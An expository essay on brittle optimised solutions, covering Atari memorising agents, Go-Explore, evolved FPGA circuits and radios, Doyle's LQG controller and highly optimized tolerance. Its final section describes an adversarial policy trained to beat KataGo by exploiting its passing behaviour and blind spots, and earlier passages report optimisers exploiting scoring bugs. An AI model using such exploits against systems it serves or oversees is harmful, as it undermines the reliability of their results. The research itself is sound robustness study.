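Suppose the Brute presses right and then fire in its first game and earns 10 points. In a later game it presses right and then, by chance, left, which earns 30. Working backwards, it raises its estimate for pressing right at the start from 10 to 30. From then on it presses right and then left, apart from occasional random actions. One success is enough because in a deterministic game the same sequence always earns 30 points.

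Machado and colleagues cite an earlier paper reporting that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. They got more mixed results in a different test, with five games and 50 million frames of play. The Brute won at *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* but lost at the other three. In *Freeway* it scored 1.1, while the learning programs scored about 32. So memorising is not always the best method, even under nominal conditions.

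### Sticky actions

To separate memorisers from programs that respond to the game, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. On each frame there is a fixed probability ς that the game repeats the previous action instead of the one the program has just chosen. If the program chooses a at time t, the game executes

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

They set ς to 0.25. A new action then has a 75 per cent chance of starting on time. The probability that it starts exactly k frames late is 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a frame, or less than six milliseconds. (The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped, which would make long delays common.)

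Such small delays would hardly bother a human player, but they quickly ruin a recording. If a sequence changes buttons 20 times, the probability that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

The comparison includes DQN (deep Q-network), a neural network that learns to estimate, from recent screens, the future score for each action. The table gives average scores with and without sticky actions.

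| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In *Asterix*, the Brute went from nearly twice DQN's score to about a tenth of it. In *Space Invaders*, it lost 90 per cent of its score, while DQN's score stayed about the same. A third program, which combined a simpler learning rule with hand-designed visual features, lost 18 to 19 per cent in these two games.

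In these experiments, each program faced sticky actions during training as well as testing, so the Brute had 50 million frames in which to adapt, but it still failed. A late press usually leads to a screen that is missing from the stored history, so the Brute has no information about what to do next and acts at random. More practice helps little, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

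Machado and colleagues also reproduced an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that tests brittleness more directly. Agents evolved without noise did much worse under several mild kinds of noise. Agents evolved with some noise scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions changed. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier arithmetic on selection.

The kind of noise also matters. Before sticky actions, researchers often made a program wait for a random number of frames at the start of each game. This stops a single recording from working, but everything after the start remains deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. In *Freeway*, the initial wait has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones, however, can make even sound play fail. In *Q\*bert*, where the character hops around a pyramid, one wrong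 action can send it over the edge and lose a life. Under sticky actions, a careful program can stop pressing before the character reaches the edge, and the old action will probably end in time.

*Q\*bert* also contains a bug that a program can exploit with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues, who learned of the bug from another researcher, mention it briefly to illustrate a weakness of tests that vary only the starting state. Such tests would leave the timing intact, whereas sticky actions would usually disrupt it.

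### Go-Explore

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards, so a program that learns from its score gets very little feedback. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by splitting the task into two phases. The first searches a deterministic version of the game for any solution, however brittle. The second uses that solution to train a strategy that works despite noise.

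The first phase shrinks each screen to a grid of 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats screens that look the same at this resolution as one "cell". For every cell it has reached, it stores the best route and a saved state of the emulator. It then picks a cell, loads the saved state and takes random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a cell's stored route when it finds one that scores higher, or a shorter one with the same score. This phase needs no neural network. It uses saved states much as a speedrunner does, and produces open-loop recordings.

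In 57 of 100 attempts, the first phase solved the first level within 1.2 billion frames. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring recording used a little-known bug called the treasure room curse. The last room of a level contains gems worth 1,000 points each, and the game normally moves the player to the next level after a short time. A specific sequence of actions prevents this, so the player can stay and collect new gems indefinitely.

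The bug is in the game's rules for awarding points, and the search had no information that the designers wanted players to move on. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these recordings before the second phase, so the experiment does not show whether the exploit would still work with noise. It might, because nothing forces the player out of the room after triggering the bug.

The second phase starts a neural network near the end of a recording and trains it to score at least as well as the recording from there. Each time it succeeds, the starting point moves a little earlier, until the network can play from the beginning. Training includes random waits at the start and sticky actions, so the network has to learn to recover from mistimed presses. It doesn't have to copy the recording, so it can drop wasted moves such as a detour into a dead end. With a single recording, 40 per cent of attempts succeeded,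 but all five attempts succeeded when the network could learn from ten recordings.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tried versions in which the first phase could use extra game information, such as the character's position and the room number. In all versions, the final networks still played from the screen alone.

| Game and version | First-phase score | Final score with noise | Frames in second phase | Days |
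|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, screen only | 57,439 | 43,763 | 4.35 billion | 2.4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, extra information | 148,220 | 666,474 | 4.59 billion | 2.6 |
| Pitfall, extra information | 70,264 | 59,494 | 8.20 billion | 4.5 |

In the first row, making the solution robust took more than three times as many frames as finding it. The drop in score in that row is a poor measure of how much robustness lowers the score, because the first-phase average includes recordings that used the treasure room bug. The final score was still above the human expert average of 34,900.

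The closed-loop networks in the second row were trained on recordings that stopped at the end of level 3, but they went on to solve about 50 levels on average. One of them, playing without the usual time limit, solved 1,441 levels and scored 18 million points. Later levels are nearly identical to the third except for the timing of hazards, so the networks generalised only over a narrow set of conditions. Even so, a recording repeated for each new level would probably have failed, because its button presses were fixed to the old timing.

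Turning the recordings into a robust strategy was harder in *Pitfall*. The second phase succeeded only after Ecoffet and colleagues cut the full-length recordings roughly in half. They suggest that this is because the game contains places that look almost identical but require different actions. A recording works in such places without any information about where the character is. A network that plays from the screen has to remember how it got there, and it had little chance to learn that because its training started at many points in the middle of the game.

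*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work that covered more games, compared scores before and after the second phase in 11 difficult games. The final networks, which faced sticky actions, scored higher than the first-phase average in seven games, the same in one and lower in three. The largest proportional drop was in *Gravitar*, from 13,385 to 7,588. The comparison favoured the networks because they could learn from ten recordings and follow the best one. Even so, the results suggest that a robust strategy need not score worse than the brittle one it came from.

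The first phase beat average human scores in all 55 games the researchers tried, but they skipped the second phase in 44 of them because it would have required too many resources. The high scores in those 44 games therefore come from recordings. Other algorithms had already learned to play most of those games well.

Some brittle solutions may have no robust version. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a program that has to cross a busy road, either on foot through the traffic or by a longer route over a bridge. In a deterministic simulation, the search can find one exact sequence of steps that misses every car. Because this sequence is shorter than the bridge route, it replaces that route in the archive. The second phase then receives only recordings of crossings through traffic, which no amount of training can make reliable. Keeping more of the slower recordings would help, since the network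 could use the bridge route instead.

Another remedy is to explore with noise from the start, using a trained network to return to earlier cells instead of loading saved states. Routes that depend on lucky timing then fail often enough during the search to reveal the problem. In the 2021 paper, this version, given extra game information, averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 in *Pitfall*. The two-phase version averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571. The noisy version's scores were still rising when training stopped, so more training might have narrowed the gap. Ecoffet and colleagues found that routes too dependent on luck to reproduce were not a major obstacle in these experiments.

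## Electronic circuits designed by simulated evolution

Speedrunners' recordings often fail on consoles because emulators leave out physical details. Testing every candidate on real hardware avoids that problem, but the resulting design may then depend on details of the one device used for testing. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex showed how strong this dependence can be in a 1996 experiment with a reprogrammable chip.

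### Thompson's tone detector

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. Bits in its memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10 by 10 corner of a 64 by 64 grid. The circuit received a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz and had to output a steady 5 volts for one frequency and a steady 0 volts for the other.

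The circuit had no clock, which would have made the task easy, and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in under 5 nanoseconds, while the faster wave repeats every 0.1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each a complete configuration of the 100 cells. A computer loaded each string onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 from high-ranking parents. It often combined two parents to make a new string, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

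For each test, the computer played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. If A is the total for the 1 kHz bursts and B the total for the 10 kHz bursts, then

score = |k₁A − k₂B| / 10.

The absolute value allows either tone to produce the high output. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. Without this correction, such circuits scored above zero because the integrator measured the two tones slightly differently, and the search got stuck on them. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below a threshold, but that failed because evolution needs a score that rewards small improvements.

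The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one was roughly copying its input, and by generation 2,800 its only defect was rapid glitches during one tone. The last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks. Testing took nearly all of that time, since 250,000 tests at five seconds each take about two weeks.

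### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson traced the wiring back from the output, which ruled out about half of them. A program then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and undid the change whenever performance fell. He checked the least influential cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

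Some of the 32 cells had no path of wires to the output. Holding one of these, in the top-left corner, at a constant value caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, but another, at the bottom right, was essential even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

Engineers who later probed the circuit found that it becomes static within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again, it settles on the right output for the length of the pulse, even though it was inactive while the pulse lasted. They could not reproduce this in a digital simulation or by rebuilding the circuit from separate chips. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon. The unconnected cells lie along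 the paths of sensitive signals and seem to adjust the signals' delays.

The circuit is not elegant by the definition used here, but a partial analysis gave some reason to trust it. Every high half of the wave returns the logic to the same state, so the circuit is unlikely to start misbehaving after days of normal operation. The five-second tests were too short to rule out such a delayed failure.

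### Changes of position, chip and temperature

When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score. But another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Nominally identical chips can differ noticeably. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes a test in which one hand-designed oscillator was loaded onto four modern chips of the same type. The oscillator's frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent.

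During the original evolution, the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones occasionally flipped to the wrong value for a brief period. The circuit has no clock, so it can measure time only by the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

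These losses are too small to make the circuit brittle in the sense used here. However, the score averages voltage over half a second, while a device that reads the output might react to a single false pulse. A circuit that loses 7 per cent of its score could therefore be useless for some purposes.

### A circuit evolved on four chips

Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, much as robotics researchers vary the conditions in a simulator. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a smaller version of this test with four chips. *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva, Floriano and Goldman, 2009) explains the method and results.

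The task was the same. The four chips differed in where they were made, their temperature, their power supply and their connection to the computer, and each candidate occupied a different region on each chip. If E₁ to E₄ are a candidate's scores on the four chips, its overall score was

F = the lowest of E₁, E₂, E₃ and E₄.

The search therefore maximised worst-case performance. It calculated each E much as before, but subtracted a penalty for unwanted switching of the output. It kept a single circuit instead of a population of 50, and produced each variant by making three random changes to the cells' settings.

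The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change in its output, and cooling it to −50 °C did not disturb it, whereas an open window had disturbed its predecessor. But it took several cycles of the input to register a change of tone, instead of half a cycle. Each test also required four working chips instead of one, although the chips could run in parallel.

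The experiment also provided an external 6 MHz clock, which the evolving circuits could use or ignore. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stable time reference rather than from selection across four chips. Evolving a circuit on a single chip with the same clock would help separate the two explanations.

The robust circuit was also easier to analyse. A standard circuit simulator reproduced its behaviour using clean binary signals and ordinary component delays, with no fine adjustment, though it ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip. The central mechanism is an oscillator of only three cells, which ends each cycle in a changed state for one tone but not for the other. The remaining cells delay the feedback so that the final output is steady. Even so, Silva and colleagues wrote that the circuit's behaviour was still not completely understood.

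The likely reason is that manufacturers ensure a chip's digital behaviour is the same on every copy, while finer electrical properties vary. Scoring each circuit by its worst result on four chips eliminates circuits that depend on one chip's electrical properties, so it favours digital behaviour, which engineers already have tools to analyse. Selecting for robustness seems to have made the design easier to understand, although the score did not reward clarity.

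### The evolved radio

An evolved circuit can also depend on the instruments used to measure it. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, describes circuits evolved to oscillate at a chosen frequency. They actually ran at a multiple of it, but a measurement error called aliasing made them appear to run at the target frequency. Aliasing also makes filmed wheels seem to turn slowly, because the camera takes pictures too rarely to show how far the wheels have turned.

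Layzell's later oscillator experiment used a hardware converter to prevent aliasing. As Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, reported in 2002, the goal was to produce a 25 kHz signal from ten transistors without any capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's timing. A board of programmable switches connected the transistors. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|),

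where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency in hertz and k a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. At or below 60 Hz, only a counted, so that a circuit could not earn frequency points by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the fitness formula rewarded strong output even if it was only noise. In 10 of 20 runs, evolution produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. These circuits depended heavily on their individual parts, and replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent.

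Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and would have had nothing to amplify in a room without computers. They scored well because the signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected to a switch that had a very high resistance because it was open. Layzell had blocked interference from the mains, but not from the computers.

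Other circuits depended on different parts of the laboratory. One stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, because current was flowing to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They started again when reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

Bird and Layzell were more interested in what the radio made possible than in its unreliability. They argued that a simulation could not have produced it, because programmers include only the influences they expect to matter. The radio's evolution resembled that of the middle ear bones, which were once parts of gills and jaws. They acknowledged that such circuits do not always work in new conditions, and compared them to organisms that specialise in an unchanging habitat.

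A circuit can also score well by luck if it is measured only briefly. Whitley and colleagues evolved a circuit to produce a target number of pulses per second, and it achieved the maximum score. When they measured it repeatedly, its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

### Changing goals and connection costs

Thompson thought it unsurprising that his circuit had no separate parts with separate jobs, because nothing in the search favoured them. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, looked for conditions that would. They worked in simulation, with circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Their main example used four inputs and two goals:

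goal 1 = (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

goal 2 = (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so both goals require the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the results. An engineer would build each XOR from four NAND gates. Combining the two results takes two more gates for AND or three for OR, for a total of 10 gates for goal 1 and 11 for goal 2.

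Circuits evolved for goal 1 alone were compact but tangled, with no clear division into parts. When the goal switched every 20 generations, evolution produced circuits with a separate module for each XOR and another to combine their outputs. After a switch, such a circuit can keep both XOR modules and change only a few connections in the third. A tangled circuit may need changes throughout, so its descendants are less likely to adapt before the goal changes again. This advantage depends on the goals sharing sub-problems. If the goals were unrelated, selection would not favour keeping an XOR module after a switch.

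Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modularity can evolve without changing goals. They evolved simulated neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a small artificial retina. Some runs selected only for performance, while others also selected for fewer connections. The networks also selected for fewer connections were significantly more modular and adapted to new tasks more quickly. Under this selection, a connection between the two halves has to improve performance enough to outweigh the disadvantage of adding it, and few do when the halves can be processed separately.

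These experiments suggest that optimised designs are more likely to look elegant when the optimiser has to reuse parts or is penalised for each connection. Scoring performance on one fixed task creates neither pressure. In both experiments, though, the researchers chose problems that divide into parts, so the searches found a structure that was already there. A problem without such a structure might have only tangled solutions, even under these pressures.

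A circuit with few working cells can still be very hard to understand, as were the 32 cells that remained in Thompson's circuit. He suspected that his search had indirectly favoured circuits with few working cells, since a mutation in an unused cell does no harm. A modular circuit is not necessarily robust, since its modules could all rely on the same quirk of one chip.

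## An optimal controller with no safety margin

Thompson's evolved circuit was sensitive to its surroundings, and nobody could fully explain how it worked. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle described a brittle strategy that engineers can derive in a few lines. It is the exact optimum for its problem, so its brittleness doesn't come from a lucky score or a faulty simulator. It also observes and corrects the system continuously, unlike the recorded button presses that fail on real consoles.

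### How the controller works

A controller measures a system and sets how hard to push it, as an autopilot does when it moves an aircraft's control surfaces. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal under the assumptions in its name. The system is linear, meaning its rate of change is a weighted sum of its current state and the push, plus noise. The quantity the controller minimises is quadratic, a long-run average of squared deviations from the target and squared effort. The noise is Gaussian, or normally distributed.

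The controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state, so it has to estimate the rest. It does this with a Kalman filter, which uses a model to predict the next measurement and then corrects the estimate by a fixed multiple of the prediction error. The controller pushes in proportion to the corrected estimate.

Engineers admire the derivation because it splits the problem in two. They can work out the best push as if the whole state were visible, and the best estimate without considering what the push is for. The resulting strategy is elegant, since the controller just estimates the state and then acts on the estimate. As Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, this combination is optimal even among nonlinear rules that use the same past measurements.

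By the mid-1970s, design studies for the F-8C aircraft and the Trident submarine had exposed practical failings in LQG controllers. Engineers wanted to know how large a modelling error these controllers were guaranteed to tolerate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose full abstract is "There are none", showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin for such errors.

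### Doyle's example

Doyle's system has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, which the controller should keep near zero:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + mu + w

measurement y = x₁ + v

Here u is the push, w is noise of strength σ that disturbs both quantities equally, and v is measurement noise of strength 1. The actuator is the device that delivers the push, and m is its true strength relative to the model. The controller is designed for m = 1 and minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q penalises deviations more heavily.

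The optimal push is −f times the sum of the two estimates, and the optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the prediction error, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q = σ = 60, both square roots are √64 = 8, so f = d = 10.

To check stability, we follow the two real quantities and the two estimates together. Their errors grow or shrink like e^(st), where s is any root of a fourth-degree equation. The system is stable only if every root has a negative real part, which requires all the coefficients to be positive. Only the last two depend on m:

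coefficient of s: d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df = 16 + 200(m − 1)

constant term: 1 + (1 − m)df = 1 + 100(1 − m)

The constant term is positive only if m is below 1.01, and the coefficient of s is positive only if m is above 0.92. These conditions are necessary for stability but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. So the optimal controller fails if the actuator is slightly more than 1 per cent stronger than in the model.

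The upper limit is the value of m at which the controller holds x₁ in place but doesn't return it to zero. Holding x₁ at a constant value c takes a steady push of c/m, and given a constant measurement c, the controller eventually settles on a push of 100c/101. The two are equal at m = 1.01, so the system can rest at any distance from zero. When m is slightly higher, the system drifts away. At m = 1.02 an error doubles about every 16 units of time, slowly enough for a short test to miss the failure.

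Changing the weights cannot give this design a large safety margin. Since f and d are always greater than 4, df is greater than 16, and the upper limit is below 1 + 1/16, or 1.0625. Increasing q or σ moves it closer to 1. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version with q = σ = 1,000 and ten updates a second, which tolerates an actuator at most 0.07 per cent too strong. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often treated such increases as an informal way to make a controller less sensitive. He added that margins can also vanish for systems that are stable without any control.

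A better search would not help either. The optimum is unique, so any learning method that minimised this cost function perfectly would find the same controller.

### The guarantee with full information

If the controller measured x₁ and x₂ directly, the same push rule with f = 10 would be stable for every m above 0.2. The brittleness comes from combining the push rule with the filter, which uses the wrong m to predict the effect of each push.

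Optimal controllers that see the full state are guaranteed a safety margin. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace this guarantee to an inequality proved by Rudolf Kalman. Let L be the complex number that describes how a wave at a given frequency changes in size and timing after one trip around the feedback loop. The loop is on the edge of instability if L = −1. Kalman's inequality ensures that L is at least 1 away from −1 at every frequency.

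A change in actuator strength turns L into mL, which equals −1 only if L = −1/m. For every m above ½, −1/m is less than 1 away from −1, and L cannot come that close to −1. The actuator can therefore lose up to half its strength, or become stronger without limit, without destabilising the system. By a similar argument, the system tolerates a phase shift of up to 60 degrees, so a wave can arrive up to a sixth of a cycle late. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the result to systems with several controls, and to some nonlinear or time-varying changes.

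Engineers still rely on this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares two aircraft controllers that have equally large safety margins in the case tested. Only the one based on Kalman's inequality is certain to keep those margins at every other flight condition in the design.

The guarantee covers only a specific set of perturbations. Holmberg, in *Comments on “A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators”*, discusses an example by Zhang and Fu in which a full-state controller has an arbitrarily small margin against changes in the system itself, rather than in the actuator. Holmberg found that the proposed remedy failed to stabilise even the nominal system. The guarantee also assumes continuous control. Lee and colleagues give an example with control in discrete steps, where the margin can shrink toward zero even with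 full information.

### Designing for the worst case

After Doyle's result, engineers developed robust control, which makes the set of possible systems part of the problem. Instead of minimising cost for one model, the designer specifies a set M of models and chooses the controller K that minimises

the highest J(K, P) for any model P in M,

where J is now a cost, so lower is better. This usually sacrifices nominal performance, because the LQG controller already has the lowest possible cost for the nominal model, and any different controller costs more there.

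Doyle suggested a simpler remedy, designing the filter as if the system had more noise than it does. The filter then relies less on its model. The table shows the results for the example above, keeping f = 10 and adding fictitious noise only to x₂, where the push enters. The costs are calculated with the real noise.

| Fictitious noise | Stable range of m | Cost at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 8,000 |
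| 360 | 0.64 to 1.16 | 18,800 |
| 1,680 | 0.52 to 1.29 | 33,500 |
| 9,408 | 0.42 to 1.54 | 76,400 |

A controller that measured the full state would have a cost of 3,000. Any cost above that comes from estimation errors, which the fictitious noise makes larger.

Suppose the actuator's true strength could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The LQG controller is unstable at both ends of that range, so its worst-case cost is unlimited. The controller designed with fictitious noise of 360 has a worst-case cost of about 20,500, at m = 1.1. A designer minimising worst-case cost would therefore choose the second controller, even though its cost under nominal conditions is more than twice as high. A full worst-case method might find a compromise with a lower cost, since the controllers in the table differ only in their filters.

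The same choice came up in work on LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG designs for one of LIGO's alignment systems with a hand-tuned controller. Every LQG design that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. The researchers improved the margins by adding an H-infinity bound, which limits how much the loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency.

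*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that every LQG controller tolerates some error in its model, but the amount depends on the system. Doyle's result does not mean that all LQG controllers are dangerously fragile, but engineers have to check each case. Lee and colleagues call their own variant of Doyle's example contrived, but add that similar sensitivity occurs more generally in systems that respond strongly to pushes in some directions and weakly in others. Some systems, including some that initially move the wrong way when pushed, are fragile under any controller.

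Fragile problems can also be hard to learn from data. In Lee and colleagues' variant, one number sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on effort. When that number falls by a factor of 100, any learning algorithm needs about 1,000 times as much data to get equally close to optimal performance, once it has enough data for their formula to apply. A more accurate sensor makes this problem harder, because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive and leaves less room for error.

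### Highly optimized tolerance

A worst-case design protects only against the models in its set. Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson argued that this limitation is typical of systems tuned to cope with uncertainty. They named the pattern highly optimized tolerance (HOT) in 1999. Such systems perform well and resist the disturbances they were designed for, but they are extremely sensitive to design flaws and to disturbances nobody planned for.

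In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle illustrate this with a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each square is either empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over the places where sparks may land.

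When trees are planted at random on a large grid, the yield rises until about 59 per cent of the squares are full. Beyond that density, the trees join into one huge cluster that a single spark can destroy. An optimiser can plant far more densely if it is given the probability of a spark in each place. Carlson and Doyle's procedure adds one tree at a time wherever it most improves the expected yield. Although it optimises only the next tree's position, it reaches yields above 0.9. It produces compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, with smaller blocks where sparks are more common.

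To see the drawback of this tuning, suppose that 120 trees stand in a row and nine firebreaks divide them into ten blocks. Nine in ten sparks hit one of the first 24 trees, and the rest hit the other 96. The best layout has six blocks of 4 trees followed by four blocks of 24. A spark then burns an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6 trees, compared with 12 if all the blocks are equal.

If sparks become equally likely everywhere, the tuned layout loses an average of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 24 = 20 trees, while the equal blocks still lose 12. If every spark hits the last 96 trees, the tuned layout loses 24. Equal blocks minimise the worst-case loss, because any other layout with nine firebreaks allows a fire of more than 12 trees.

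In the full grid, one tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire spread into the next block. Random forests are much less sensitive to such details, but one planted as densely as the optimised forest would lose most of its trees to a typical spark. The optimised forest could therefore get considerably worse and still be the better choice. Designers can also plant less densely, giving up some yield, and use the space to protect against gaps in the firebreaks or multiple sparks.

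Much of the interest in HOT came from a different claim, that fires in the optimised forest follow a power law. The probability of a fire above a given size falls roughly as a fixed power of that size, so very large fires are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. In *The power of design*, Newman (2000) wrote that the theory could help explain why power laws appear in so many fields.

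*Re-inventing Willis* objects that in a generalised version of the model, Carlson and Doyle get their power law of failure sizes only by assuming other power laws. The paper's own derivation still has to assume two. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that the result may instead be another heavy-tailed distribution, depending on the system's objective and constraints. These objections weaken HOT as an explanation of power laws, but the fragility in the row of trees does not depend on any power law. Carlson and Doyle called power laws the least consequential feature of HOT systems.

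It is less certain how far this fragility extends to real systems. Carlson and Doyle stressed that the model does not realistically represent any specific system and is at best remotely connected with forest management. One of their physical examples is water in a pipe. In a rough, twisting pipe, the flow becomes turbulent at a certain Reynolds number (a measure that increases with speed). In a straight, smooth pipe, it can stay orderly at 100 times that number, but vibration or slight roughness can make it turbulent. They also mentioned computer networks, power grids and living cells, which survive many ordinary failures but can collapse after an unusual one. They acknowledged that it is difficult to measure how much of this comes from design without studying each system in detail, so these examples fit the theory but do not test it.

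## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple attacks

Learning by playing itself prepares a Go program mainly for opponents that play the way it does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that plays very differently. This opponent beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in nearly every game, although it plays Go about as well as a beginner.

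### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Like AlphaZero, KataGo searches ahead using a neural network. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches, and with 128 visits per move KataGo already plays better than any person.

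KataGo trains by playing games against itself. Its network learns to predict which moves the search favoured and who won, and the improved network plays the next games. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

The opponent in these games is always about as strong as the learner, but it also has the same misjudgements. If the network wrongly rates a shape as safe, the shape's owner doesn't defend it, and the other player doesn't attack it because the same estimate implies that an attack would waste moves. The shape survives, which seems to confirm the estimate.

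Varying the starting positions helps somewhat. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) explains that AlphaZero starts every training game from the empty board, while KataGo starts some games after a few random moves or from altered versions of earlier positions. But Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but there is no such proof for KataGo's actual training.

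### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a much smaller network to beat it. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but had no access to its weights. Since the attacker began with random play, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved to a stronger version or one that searched more.

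The first successful attack exploited the end of the game. A Go game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, stray enemy stones can stop an area from counting as territory, even if human players would consider those stones lost. The attacker left such stones on the board. KataGo typically passed when it estimated that it was ahead by about 135 points, and the attacker then passed too and won by about 86.

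This attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. But it stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, or followed a simple rule against passing too early.

With that rule in place, Wang and colleagues repeated the training and got a different attack. The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

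Wang and colleagues estimate that the attacker was trained with 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 10 per cent because it uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

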